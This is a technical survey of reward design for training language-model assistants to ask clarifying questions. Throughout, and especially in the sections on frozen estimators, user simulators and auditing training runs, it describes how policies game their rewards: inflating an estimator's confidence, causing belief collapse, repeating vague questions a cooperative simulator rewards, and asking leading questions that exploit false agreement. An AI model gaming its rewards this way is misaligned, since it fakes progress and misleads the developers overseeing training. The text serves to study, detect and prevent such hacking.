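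### Why a frozen copy failed in one experiment and helped in another

A frozen estimator still reads text that the policy writes, and its weaknesses don't change, so the policy has the whole training run to find them. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the policy raised a frozen model's confidence by appending an already solved problem to its answers. The policy did not learn to do this when it scored itself, which seems to contradict the result of Li and colleagues.

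Zhao and colleagues' frozen model scored confidence in text that the policy had just written, so the policy could write text that was easy to be confident about. Li and colleagues' frozen model scores the correct answer from the dataset, which the policy cannot change. The policy's text serves only as context and appears in both terms of the subtraction, one with the user's reply and one without. Freezing the estimator should therefore be much safer when the text it scores comes from the training data.

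An entropy reward falls between these cases. If the developer fixes the list of intents, the policy cannot choose what the estimator assigns probabilities to. But a persuasive sentence in the transcript still raises the policy's reward, even if it points to the wrong intent. The likelihood gain would penalise such a sentence.

### Separate models as judges

A judge is a separate model that reads the conversation and reports a belief. It shares no weights with the policy and may be better at reasoning, but its probabilities have to remain accurate while the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured whether they do. Their judge has about 26 billion parameters and answers a question with fixed options, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. It returns a probability for each option in one pass, without generating text or consulting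 the right answer. They asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, and then corrected the probability p with

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ is the inverse function. They fitted the two numbers a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and froze the judge and its correction before training began.

The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, wrote 25,600 answers during training, and the judge's calibration error on them was 0.074. A more conventional judge, built on the same underlying model but reading its probabilities from the next predicted token, had an error of 0.141. The frozen judge's average score stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so on average it never over-rewarded the policy. The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A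 policy trained with the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

The calibration broke down when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed. The judge then gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers of which 17% were correct. This may be partly because the share of correct answers had changed from 36% among the answers used for the correction. Suppose a calibrated judge gives an answer from that earlier mixture a probability of 50%. The odds before reading the answer were 0.36 to 0.64, so reading it must have raised them by a factor of 1.78. The same evidence supports a probability of just 27% if 17% of answers are correct, and 82% if 72% are correct. A judge that still gives 50% is overconfident in the first case and too cautious in the second.

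The same shift can occur when training succeeds. As a clarification policy learns to ask better questions, more of its conversations will indicate the right intent, and a judge calibrated on early conversations may be underconfident on later ones.

This evidence comes from one random seed, one small policy and mathematics only, and the authors work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. The run lasted 100 updates, and the exploit that Zhao and colleagues saw appeared at around the hundredth, so the absence of hacking is only mildly reassuring. The judge was also about fifteen times the size of the policy, an advantage that a developer training its largest model will not have. Scoring ran on a separate graphics processor and took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step.

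Questions with fixed options suit clarification well, since the options can be the intents themselves, but the order of the options matters. The conventional judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on a benchmark of model-written answers without averaging over orders. If an estimator favoured whichever intent came first, a policy that controlled the order could learn to put its preferred guess first.

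A judge model can also measure uncertainty by counting the remaining candidates. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, trained a model that asks users which object in a video they want it to outline. After each conversation, a 32-billion-parameter judge reads the dialogue and descriptions of all the candidate objects, then counts how many candidates remained after each turn. If N equally likely candidates remain, the entropy is log₂ N. The reward is the share of the starting entropy that the conversation removed, plus the share of questions that reduced the count. Going from eight candidates to two gives an entropy term of (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67, and going from eight to one gives 1.

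The policy cannot raise this reward by becoming more confident, because the judge counts the remaining candidates. But with eight candidates, seven questions that eliminate one object each earn the maximum on both terms, as do three questions that each halve the list. A suggestion such as "You mean the white car, right?" also earns the full amount if the user says yes, because a count of one doesn't show whether the remaining object is the right one. The user simulator in this experiment knows the target and should reject wrong suggestions. But the same model plays the user and does the counting, so a misreading of the video could affect both.

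The two judge-based rewards raised outline quality from 46.4 to 48.9 on a 100-point scale and reduced the average number of questions from 3.8 to 2.8. The entropy term by itself added 1.1 points. With both terms, a training step took 295 seconds instead of 221.

Giving the judge the true answer can bring back the incentive for false certainty. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After two lifts, the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with equal probability. Suppose a judge that knows the right cup scores the agent by the share of its claims that are true. Naming both cups scores 1/2. Naming only cup 4 scores 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2, so the judge doesn't discourage guessing. If the evidence favoured cup 4 by 70% to 30%, naming it alone would average 0.7 and beat the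 honest answer.

The log probability of the truth, a proper scoring rule, does not have this flaw. With the same evidence, stating 70% and 30% scores −0.88 bits on average, while stating 97% and 3% scores −1.55.

### Computing the belief exactly

For some tasks, code can compute the belief with Bayes' rule, given a complete list of intents and the probability of every reply under each one. The calculation doesn't use the policy's confidence, reasoning or weights, so the policy has no way to cause belief collapse.

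Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built two tasks of this kind in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* In one, a model diagnoses a faulty circuit from instrument readings. For example, current in the main line rules out a dead battery and an open switch. In the other, based on Wason's number experiment, the model works out which rules fit a series of labelled triples. After each turn, the model lists the hypotheses that are still possible, and a program compares its list with the correct one. The reward is the number of hypotheses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If only C and D remain possible out of four hypotheses, listing both earns 1, while listing only C or listing all four earns 1/2. A lucky guess earns nothing extra, because the program scores the list against the evidence, regardless of which hypothesis is true.

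Training on this reward made beliefs much more accurate. The table shows how often a 9-billion-parameter model failed before and after training on the number task alone. A case counts as a failure if any of three attempts goes wrong, so the percentages are high.

| Requirement | Number task, before | Number task, after | Circuit task, before | Circuit task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a belief when new evidence is redundant | 47% | 6% | 43% | 20% |
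| Change a belief when evidence is corrected | 60% | 8% | 63% | 21% |
| Ignore irrelevant text | 84% | 19% | 95% | 35% |

Training included neither irrelevant text nor the circuit task, so part of the skill transferred. This suggests building a better estimator by training a model on problems whose correct beliefs a program can check, then freezing it and using it to score another model's conversations. Xu and colleagues trained their model to track its own beliefs and did not use it to estimate a reward.

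Sin and colleagues reward actions instead of stated beliefs. Their simulator specifies what each action would reveal, so it can compute the exact probability of every answer after every step. It then calculates how likely an ideal player with those probabilities would be to choose each possible next action. The reward is the logarithm of that likelihood for the action the agent chooses. In the cup game, lifting cup 2 or cup 4 earns about 0, while answering "cup 4" earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there. The agent also writes down the answers it considers possible, but this list doesn't affect the reward.

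Training on exact beliefs raised the accuracy of three vision-language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on all three benchmarks tested, by 17.1 percentage points on average. The models had not seen two of the benchmarks in training. One of these, a set of household robot tasks, has no exact probabilities to compute. Accuracy on it still rose by 14 to 33 points, so a policy can learn from exact beliefs in a closed world and improve in an open one. Models trained with a language-model judge that had access to the answer improved by 7.9 points on average and needed 1.6 times as much computing time in the one comparison that reports it. Those models were also trained with a different learning algorithm, so the difference isn't due to the judge alone.

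The gain came from learning when to stop. Before training, the models gave an answer while their own line still listed several possibilities at 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient. After training, they did so at no more than 2.2% of such turns. But they did not learn to choose more informative steps. In the games used for training, they picked one of the best available actions in 40% of situations, compared with 37% for the untrained models. Sin and colleagues expect this, because the reward penalizes a premature answer heavily and an unnecessary step only slightly. Training with an exact belief can therefore make a policy keep asking until it has enough evidence without improving the questions it asks.

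Rewarding the written line as well made it match the evidence more often in a 4-billion-parameter model (57% of turns instead of 39%), but did not improve accuracy. Accuracy was about the same on the training games and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on the robot tasks. The model had come to rely too much on the line. On turns where the line named a single answer but the evidence still allowed several, the model gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, who scored only the lists and did not test whether better lists led to better decisions.

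An exact calculation can also be wrong if its inputs are wrong. The estimator that gave 2 bits for a yes to "You mean A, right?" followed Bayes' rule, but it assumed that nobody agrees falsely. This problem never arises in the tasks for which Sin and colleagues compute exact probabilities, because the observations in all of them, unlike human replies, are fully determined by the hidden state.

The list of intents can also be incomplete. Suppose one subscriber in ten wants to pause payments for two months, which is not on the list. When asked about the end date, these users may choose the end of the month as the closest option, then say they want to keep their account. The calculation wrongly assigns probability 1 to C and credits the policy with 2 bits. Adding a "something else" intent reduces this error, but someone has to estimate how users with unlisted intents would reply.

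The policy's questions cause a similar difficulty. Lifting a cup is one of a few fixed actions, but a policy can word a question in any number of ways, and the code needs reply probabilities for each wording. Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate these probabilities, so the measurement again depended on a language model. A developer can avoid this by having the policy choose from a fixed set of questions, but then the policy is never trained to write its own.

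### What the estimator should read and when to replace it

For most projects, a frozen copy that scores the true intent is a reasonable starting point. It needs no outside model, and it beat self-scoring in the direct comparison by Li and colleagues, though only in one run. An exact calculation is better for tasks like the cancellation, where the list of intents is short and the developer can measure how users reply to a fixed set of questions.

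Whichever model supplies the belief should not read the policy's reasoning, because language models have trouble ignoring text that isn't evidence. When Xu and colleagues mixed in irrelevant text in a pilot, GPT-5.2 made belief errors in 20% of 135 cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 32% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 47%, though some of those errors may have had other causes. The formulas of Li and colleagues include the policy's thinking in the conversation history, so their frozen model may read it. The effect of that thinking should largely cancel, because the same thinking appears with and without the reply, but removing it is simple and has little downside.

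The estimator needs the question, since a bare "yes" means nothing without it. To keep leading wording from shifting the belief, the code can replace the question with a neutral list of the options the policy offered, followed by the user's reply. This does not undo the wording's effect on the user. If the policy looks something up, such as the type of plan, the estimator should receive the lookup result, not the policy's summary of it. These precautions follow from how the exploits work, but none of the experiments above tests them in isolation.

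Before training, the developer should run the estimator on conversations with known intents and check its probabilities against them. The conversations should include some in which a user corrects an earlier answer, as well as false agreements at a realistic rate. The estimator's prompt should also state how common each intent is, so that the estimator doesn't keep assigning value to questions whose answers the policy can already guess.

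The developer should repeat the comparison on the policy's own conversations as training proceeds, because both the wording and the share of well-supported beliefs will change. Refitting a two-number correction may be enough. For Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, 100 labelled examples reduced the calibration error on programming answers from 0.142 to 0.090. If the estimator needs replacing, the developer can switch to a new frozen copy of the policy at a checkpoint, but only after the copy passes the same tests, since a copy of an overconfident policy would carry the overconfidence into the reward. Rewards from before and after the switch are not comparable, so the developer should rescore a fixed set of old conversations with the new estimator before interpreting a jump in the average reward.

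## Choosing who answers the questions during training

Even a correct estimator rewards the policy for whatever information the user gives, and during training the user is a program. Suppose the simulated subscriber's goal is C, and it answers "Is there anything else you'd like to tell me?" with the next item on its list of requests. Its first answer is that access should run to the end of the month, and its second is that it should keep the account. The policy has earned 2 bits of real gain. The likelihood gain would also be 2 bits, and using a frozen copy or an exact calculation would not change that. But the policy has learned to repeat a question that only works on users who behave like this one.

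### A simulator that volunteers the answer

Deng and colleagues ran into this in preliminary experiments. Their first simulator used a standard prompt for τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark on which they trained and tested. The prompt gives the simulator a hidden goal and tells it to reveal information gradually. When the policy asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the simulator took this as a cue to reveal the next part of the goal. The policy quickly converged on asking such questions repeatedly. This strategy earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex scenarios, where the assistant has to find out about particular constraints, and the conversations fell into unnatural loops.

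The paper gives no figures for these runs, so the size of the effect is unknown, but a simple example shows why training would favor the vague question. Suppose an assistant might ask about eight details, and the hidden goal contains two that the user hasn't mentioned. A specific question about one of the eight, picked at random, gets a useful reply one time in four. The vague question gets one every time, so its average reward is four times as high. The same question also works in every conversation, so training only has to make one sentence more probable.

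Real customers may also mention something useful when asked whether there is anything else. But a customer who left out a detail because they didn't know it mattered will probably say no.

A simulator can also reveal information that a real user is unlikely to know. In one example from the paper, the user wants to exchange a pair of sneakers, and the policy asks how they would like to pay. The simulated user replies with the identifier "gift_card_7711863", and the reward is 0.65. Asking the user to confirm the size and colour they had already given earns −0.05. Few customers know such a number by heart, and a shop's own records would normally contain it. Seven random digits hold about 23 bits of information, while a choice between two colours holds 1, so a reward based on the probability of the whole goal can be far larger for the identifier than for the preference. The policy's prompt includes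 an instruction not to ask for data that its tools can retrieve, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The step that cleans up the goals before scoring deliberately keeps identifiers and addresses.

One remedy would be to remove anything a customer would have to look up from both the simulator's knowledge and the text that the reward scores. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* instead chooses who answers according to the type of question. It analyses 19,022 uncertain decisions in τ-Bench conversations, which GPT-5.5 labelled and people then checked. In 89.1% of them the missing information was in records, company policy or a calculation, and the other 10.9% depended on what the user wanted. Questions about facts therefore go to a second model with read-only access to the records, which must cite a record, a calculation or a policy, or else reply "insufficient evidence". The full system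 completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 25.2% when it could only question the user and 17.4% for an agent with neither kind of help.

### Simulators that insist on specific questions

To stop the exploit during training, Deng and colleagues gave the simulated user a stricter prompt. The user shares details only when asked specific and relevant questions. If the question is vague, it says "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the policy to be more specific. If the policy copies the placeholder text from its instructions instead of writing a question, the user replies "Who are you talking to?" Without this rule, a cooperative simulator might respond to the placeholder by revealing part of the goal, and the policy would be rewarded for it.

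A 14-billion-parameter model played the strict user in training. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model with the ordinary cooperative prompt, so the policy could not succeed just by learning its training partner's habits. After training, the policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2, and its success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. This suggests that what the policy learned from the strict simulator carries over to a more forthcoming one. It doesn't show how much the strictness contributed, because the paper doesn't compare this policy with a finished one trained on the cooperative simulator.

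*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* also trains with the strict prompt, almost word for word, to prevent reward hacking, and returns to the standard prompt for testing. Its reimplementation of Deng and colleagues' method completed 22.9% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone. On a newer version of the benchmark, which adds telephone customers, the figures were 24.3% and 17.0%. So a second group has found that the method helps, but neither group has isolated the effect of the simulator.

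### Measuring what vague questions earn

Kong and colleagues checked their own method for the same exploit by comparing targeted questions, which ask for something the task needs, with generic ones such as "How can I help you today?" They made this comparison for the full method and for a version without the gate that shrinks the information reward when task outcomes within a group differ.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
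|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward of a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward of a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, for replies of similar length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
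| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions earn 0.156 more reward than generic ones overall, and 0.319 more when the replies are of similar length. Longer replies therefore don't explain the advantage. If anything, they seem to have raised the reward for generic questions.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the gate protects against reward hacking, and the comparison supports this. Without the gate, the policy earned slightly more from generic questions than from targeted ones, and its conversations grew longer. With the simulators they used, the information reward can therefore favour vague questions, so it has to be limited by task success. Even with the gate, a generic question earned 57% as much as a targeted one. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of question was overall, which makes the shares in the top two rows harder to interpret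 than the averages.

A stricter simulator removes the reward for vague questions, while a gate leaves the reward in place but reduces its influence on the update. The gate protects least in groups whose outcomes are all alike, which made up 31% to 81% of groups early in training, depending on the benchmark and the model. A developer who relies on the gate alone therefore leaves the policy most exposed while its behavior is taking shape, and using both methods adds little overhead.

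### What a strict and truthful simulator hides

A strict simulator pushes the policy towards specific questions, including leading ones. "How would you like the cancellation to work?" doesn't suggest an answer, and a real subscriber might reply with everything the assistant needs. But a strict simulator may class the question as vague and reply "Just do what I asked", so it earns no reward. The simulator always answers "You mean A, right?" because the question is specific, even though it steers the user towards A.

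The strict prompt also has no rule for wrong suggestions. It tells the simulator not to invent details, and to say it doesn't remember when asked about something its instructions leave out. A capable model that knows the user wants C will probably reject A, and then the policy never meets a user who says yes out of haste or politeness. If the policy suggests something the hidden goal doesn't mention, such as a paper receipt, the simulator should say it doesn't remember, whereas a real customer might well agree.

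Other projects restrict the replies themselves. In *Sherlock Your Queries*, Yun, Schouten and Papadopoulos (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to identify a number, a character in the game Guess Who or a photograph of a celebrity by asking yes-or-no questions. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, received the target's full description and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "I can't answer", based strictly on the facts. Questions that were malformed or impossible to answer received a small penalty instead of an information reward. Kong and colleagues used a similar rule in one of their test simulators, which plays a guessing game and answers "Yes", "No" or, if the question is truly ambiguous, "Maybe".

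| Simulated user | Response to "Anything else?" | Response to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative prompt | The next detail of the goal | No explicit rule |
| Strict prompt of Deng and colleagues | A dismissal or a request to be specific | No explicit rule |
| Yes, no or cannot answer (Yun and colleagues) | "I can't answer", with a penalty | "No" |
| Yes, no or maybe (Kong and colleagues) | No explicit rule | "No" |

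Limiting the user's replies to a few words stops the policy from exploiting vague questions, because the user can't volunteer information. This limit works well in games. Yun and colleagues' model found the right Guess Who character in every test game, up from 46% before training, and needed 6.25 questions on average. A player who always chose the best question about a single attribute would need 5.22. However, a policy trained without the information reward, using only a reward for success and a penalty for long games, did about as well, winning 99% of games with an average of 6.19 questions. When the user is truthful and the list of candidates is short, a policy can learn what to ask without an information reward.

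The same truthfulness makes the system fragile. After each answer, the code for the number and character games deletes every candidate that doesn't fit, so one wrong answer permanently deletes the true target. If a real player answered 5% of questions wrongly, at least one of six answers would be wrong in about 26% of games. Players of a guessing game can check a card, but Yun and colleagues motivate their work with people who cannot recall a celebrity's name and have only a vague idea of what to search for, while their simulated user has a full description of the target.

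Their photograph search tolerates wrong answers better. A "no" lowers the score of each image that matches the rejected feature by at most 10%, so a wrong "no" doesn't eliminate the target. The system can also recover from a bad turn. In one example, the target fell from 25th to 32nd place after two correct answers, because the image matching was noisy, and then climbed to third. A "yes" has no such limit, since the feature goes straight into the search text. The design therefore protects less against wrong agreement, the error that leading questions produce, than against wrong denials.

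### Mixing truthful, agreeable and contrary users

A developer who wants the policy to handle false agreement has to include some in training. For each conversation, the developer could draw the user from several simulators. A truthful simulator answers correctly, an agreeable one sometimes accepts a wrong suggestion, and a contrary one sometimes rejects a correct one. The contrary simulator is meant to keep the policy from learning to distrust every yes and treat every no as final. This mixture is a proposal, since none of the four methods in this section trains on one. The nearest precedent, the robustness tests of Sun and colleagues, did not include false agreement.

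Mixing simulated users without changing the estimator can backfire. Suppose 60% of conversations use the truthful simulator, 30% use an agreeable one that accepts a wrong suggestion 60% of the time, and 10% use a contrary one that rejects a correct suggestion half the time. Across the mixture, users who want something other than A say yes to "You mean A, right?" 18% of the time, and users who want A say no 5% of the time. The table shows the average gain from this question under different assumptions, starting from 25% on each intent. The neutral question about the end date yields 1 bit if everyone answers it truthfully.

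| Users in training | What the estimator assumes | Average gain reported for "You mean A, right?" |
|---|---|---|
| All truthful | Every answer is true | 0.81 |
| Mixture | Every answer is true | 1.00 |
| Mixture | The mixture's average error rates | 0.37 |
| Mixture | The error rates of the simulator in use | 0.56 |

If the reward is based on entropy and the estimator treats every answer as true, adding agreeable users to the mixture worsens the incentive to ask leading questions, because it raises the value of a leading question until it equals that of a neutral one. Rewarding likelihood gain avoids this because it penalises every false yes. With an entropy reward, the developer has to correct the estimator before adding agreeable users.

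The training code knows which simulator it drew, so it could give the estimator that simulator's exact error rates. This produces the 0.56 in the last row, which is too high because it relies on information about each user's reliability that the policy, like an assistant talking to a stranger, doesn't have. The developer should instead measure how often each simulator wrongly says yes and how often it wrongly says no, then give the estimator the average of each rate, weighted by how often each simulator appears. In a longer conversation, a correct estimator would also learn about the user from the replies, for example when someone who has just agreed to A later asks to keep watching until the end of the month.

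The agreeable simulator also has to be sensitive to wording. If it accepts "Do you want A?" and "You mean A, right?" equally often, training will not favor the more neutral version. Asking a language model to play an agreeable person is an unreliable way to get this sensitivity, since the models Braun tested did not consistently show the human tendency to say yes. A safer method is to have the simulator work out the truthful answer first, then have the code decide at random whether to replace it, with a higher rate for more leading wording. This also gives the true error rates, apart from mistakes the model makes in working out the answer.

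Those rates should come from people. One way to estimate them is to ask a sample of users who confirmed a suggestion a neutral follow-up question that sets out the alternatives, and count how many change their answer. Suppose 8 of 100 users who said yes change their answer, and the suggestion was right for half of everyone asked. Then about 8.7% of the users who wanted something else had agreed to the suggestion. Users can also answer the follow-up carelessly, so the estimate will be rough, but it is better than assuming the rate is zero. The reply probabilities that Kriz and colleagues took from GPT-5 can't be used here, because they describe uncertainty about animals, not a respondent's willingness to agree.

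### Testing on users the policy has not met

Developers already test on a different user simulator from the one used in training. Deng and colleagues changed both the simulator's prompt and its model, while *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* changed the prompt. Kong and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then tested the policy with GPT-4o-mini using an improved prompt and with the stronger GPT-4.1 using the original prompt.

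| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | GPT-4o-mini, improved prompt | GPT-4.1, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed conversational tasks | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.558 |
| Collaborative programming | 0.480 | 0.483 | 0.502 |
| Customer service | 0.173 | 0.203 | 0.215 |

The policy did at least as well with every alternative simulator, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one. But changing only the simulated user raised the customer-service score by about four percentage points, while the method's lead over the best competing method on that task was about one point. Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer mistakes by the simulated user, some of which cause failures unrelated to the policy. A developer comparing two rewards should therefore test both with the same simulator, and should report results for more than one simulator.

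These alternatives were also more helpful than the original. The improved prompt for programming tasks tells the user to offer additional relevant information when the assistant is making good progress. Training with this prompt would reward the policy for successes that depended on the volunteered information. To test for leading questions, the developer needs an alternative that errs in the other direction, such as an agreeable simulator with a different underlying model and a higher rate of false agreement than any in training. The policy's success should fall only slightly as that rate rises. A steep fall means that the policy is acting on answers it should have checked.

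Tests with people are rarer and harder to design. Deng and colleagues leave tests with real users, whose feedback may be noisy or incomplete, to future work, and Kong and colleagues use only simulated users. Sun and colleagues tested with people, but those people could check each suggestion against an image. A better test would use people with their own preferences and ask them after the conversation, in neutral wording, whether the assistant had done what they wanted. Randomly assigning some of them to an assistant that asks only neutral questions would show whether the trained policy's wording had led people to accept something they didn't want.

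## Checking a training run for gamed rewards

A rising reward curve looks the same whether the policy is asking better questions or exploiting the reward. An auditor can usually tell which is happening from the training log, if the log records the question, the reply, the full belief before and after, the true intent and the outcome. The auditor should also run every saved checkpoint on the same few hundred requests, so that a change in the requests isn't mistaken for a change in the policy.

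The table lists seven checks in the order an auditor would run them.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain against task success | The log | Any exploit that hurts the task |
| Average gain on yes-or-no turns | The log | Large exaggerations of either kind |
| Second estimator | Another model | Belief collapse |
| Calibration by turn | True intents | Belief collapse, and false agreement if the simulated users show it |
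| Predictable belief changes | Beliefs only | Belief collapse in a consistent direction |
| Swapped intents | New replies from the simulator | Both shortcuts, and which one it is |
| Counts of replies and wordings | The text of the questions | Leading and vague questions |

### Plot measured gain against task success

In an honest run, the average measured gain and the success rate rise together, whereas in a gamed run the gain keeps rising while success stalls or falls. At any single checkpoint of an honest run, conversations with a larger gain should also succeed more often. Auzina and colleagues checked this before training by having their models read Twenty Questions games played by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' belief in the secret word rose faster in the games that ended in success. An auditor who records this relationship at the start can see whether it weakens later.

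Success with too little measured gain is also suspicious. With four equally likely intents, 90% success requires at least 1.37 bits, so a policy that reaches it with a measured gain of 0.5 bits is getting information that the estimator misses, perhaps through a leak in the prompt. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) tracked the log probability that models gave to the right answer during Twenty Questions. Its abstract reports that such measurements can also be used to detect reward hacking in models trained with reinforcement learning. The abstract doesn't describe the hack, how the measurements revealed it or how often they did, so the claim is worth following up but doesn't yet support a particular test.

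According to the same abstract, a flat belief curve can have an innocent explanation, because recent Qwen3 models struggle to update their beliefs even when question quality is controlled. A sample game from Auzina and colleagues shows what this can look like. The simulated user confirmed that the secret fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange, but five of the next six questions from their trained 4-billion-parameter model were only about other fruit, such as bananas and grapes.

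Success on familiar tasks can also hide a problem. Deng and colleagues trained one policy on a language model's ratings of question quality and another on the information reward. On shop tasks like those in training, both policies succeeded 18.3% of the time. On airline tasks, the policy trained on ratings succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the information reward and 14.3% with no clarifying questions. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the drop from 14.3% to 8.0% is about three tasks, but the plot should still include a second domain.

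### Compare yes-or-no turns with the 1-bit limit

A yes-or-no reply can't provide more than 1 bit of information on average. If the average measured gain on yes-or-no turns is higher than that, something other than the reply is making the belief more certain. In the earlier examples, the measured gain per question was 1.76 bits for the collapse to 97% and 1.36 bits for the leading question.

A single reply may exceed the limit if it was unlikely. However, Auzina and colleagues measured changes in log probability from about −22 to 24 nats in Twenty Questions, and 24 nats is about 35 bits. A correct reasoner could gain that much from one reply only if it had given that reply a probability of about 1 in 26 billion. Token probabilities can therefore be a poor measure of belief even without gaming, so an auditor should look at the median as well as the mean.

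Three mistakes can push an honest average over 1 bit:

- The auditor may select turns by their replies. "Is it A?" gains 2 bits whenever an honest user says yes, so a sample of yes replies always looks inflated. The selection has to depend on the question alone.
- The replies may contain more than a yes or no. In a city-guessing game that Auzina and colleagues used for testing, the simulated user answered a question about major international cities with a no, then added that its city was a historic and religious centre known for its temples.
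- The estimator may start from the wrong frequencies. If every simulated user wants A and the estimator starts at 25%, an honest "Is it A?" gains 2 bits every time.

An average estimated gain below 1 bit is weak evidence that the reward isn't being gamed. With a false agreement rate of 10%, an estimator that assigns 97% to A after a yes estimates a gain of 0.85 bits for the leading question, when the true gain is 0.56. Questions that gain almost nothing, such as "Shall I go ahead?", also lower the average, so the auditor should compute a separate average for each turn.

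### Rescore the conversations with a second estimator

The auditor next gives the same conversations, without the policy's reasoning, to an estimator that was not used in training. If the rewards aren't being gamed, the two estimators disagree by roughly the same amount throughout the run. Under belief collapse, the gain measured by the training estimator rises while the gain measured by the other stays level. If the policy was its own estimator in training, the easiest second estimator is a frozen copy of the starting model, which Li and colleagues used for the reward. A model from a different family is better, because a copy may share the policy's weaknesses.

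Some disagreement between estimators is normal, and a correlation of 0.75 is no cause for alarm. In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), several judges read models' reasoning and estimated the probability the models gave to a proposition. GPT-4o's estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other language models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, though the human figures come from fewer than 200 estimates each. An estimator that always reports too much certainty can still correlate perfectly with an accurate one, so the auditor also needs to compare their average gains.

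The way the auditor asks for a belief can bias the answer. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies agents in simulated environments. It probes their beliefs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a key is in a box, and subtracts the bias that each question introduces. In clarification tasks, the auditor can avoid some of this bias by asking the estimator to divide 100% among all the intents.

Agreement between estimators doesn't rule out leading questions, because both may treat a yes as proof.

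### Check calibration at each turn

Since the training data includes the true intent, the auditor can collect every belief near 90% and count how often it was correct. In a run without gaming, the result should be about 90%. With 100 independent cases, chance typically moves the result by about three percentage points either way, so 85% could be chance, but 70% would be suspicious.

Pooling all turns can hide errors. Beliefs of 90% that are right 80% of the time after the first question and 100% of the time after the third can average out to look perfectly calibrated. Turns from the same conversation also aren't independent. Separating beliefs that follow a yes from those that follow a no can reveal further errors. In the subscription example, with 60% false agreement, an estimator that puts 97% on A after a yes is right only 36% of the time, while its beliefs after a no are accurate.

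Two kinds of gaming pass this check. First, if 97% of training users want A, a policy that always jumps to 97% confidence in A is perfectly calibrated even if it ignores what users say, so the auditor should repeat the check with each intent equally common. Second, if the simulated users never agree falsely, the model's beliefs after a yes will be accurate in training but wrong with real people, so this part of the check needs simulated users who sometimes agree falsely.

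### Test whether prior beliefs predict the changes

A correct reasoner's beliefs after all possible replies average back to the belief it started with. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He and colleagues turned it into a test in December 2025 that doesn't require the true answer. They take many pairs of beliefs, subtract the earlier belief b from the later one to get the change Δb, and fit the line

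Δb = β₀ + β₁ b + ε,

where ε is the part of the change that the line does not explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance between Δb and b is also zero, and so is the slope. With a positive slope, high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. At a score of 0.1, the average change from a belief of 80% is six percentage points higher than the average change from 20%.

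The tests covered six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, and three kinds of questions: forecasts of real events, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These figures apply to a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long chain.

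Telling the models to doubt their own views made little difference, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without the instruction. Having two copies of a model debate opposite sides helped more. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model.

Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but they compared different combinations of models and prompts, which can show only a correlation. They also concede that they did not show the link for paper decisions.

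The auditor can apply the test to clarification by using the belief in each intent before and after each exchange. Suppose a policy assigns 70% to intent C and 10% to each of the other three, and always moves to 97% and 1% after a reply. C rises by 27 points and the others fall by 9, a difference of 36 points. The starting beliefs differ by 60 points, so the slope is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. This use goes beyond the published experiments, which covered only models' own reasoning, without outside evidence.

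A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the policy is gaming its reward, because a policy that is merely too cautious can also produce one. If it states 70% where 85% would be right, and 30% where 15% would be right, truthful replies that settle the matter will raise the first belief by 15 points on average and lower the second by 15, which gives a slope of 0.75. Measurement noise lowers the slope, because a starting belief that was measured too high tends to be followed by an apparent fall. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and independent measurement errors have one of 0.1, a perfect reasoner gets a slope of −0.2. That is larger in magnitude than most of the effects He and colleagues found, so noise could hide real entrenchment.

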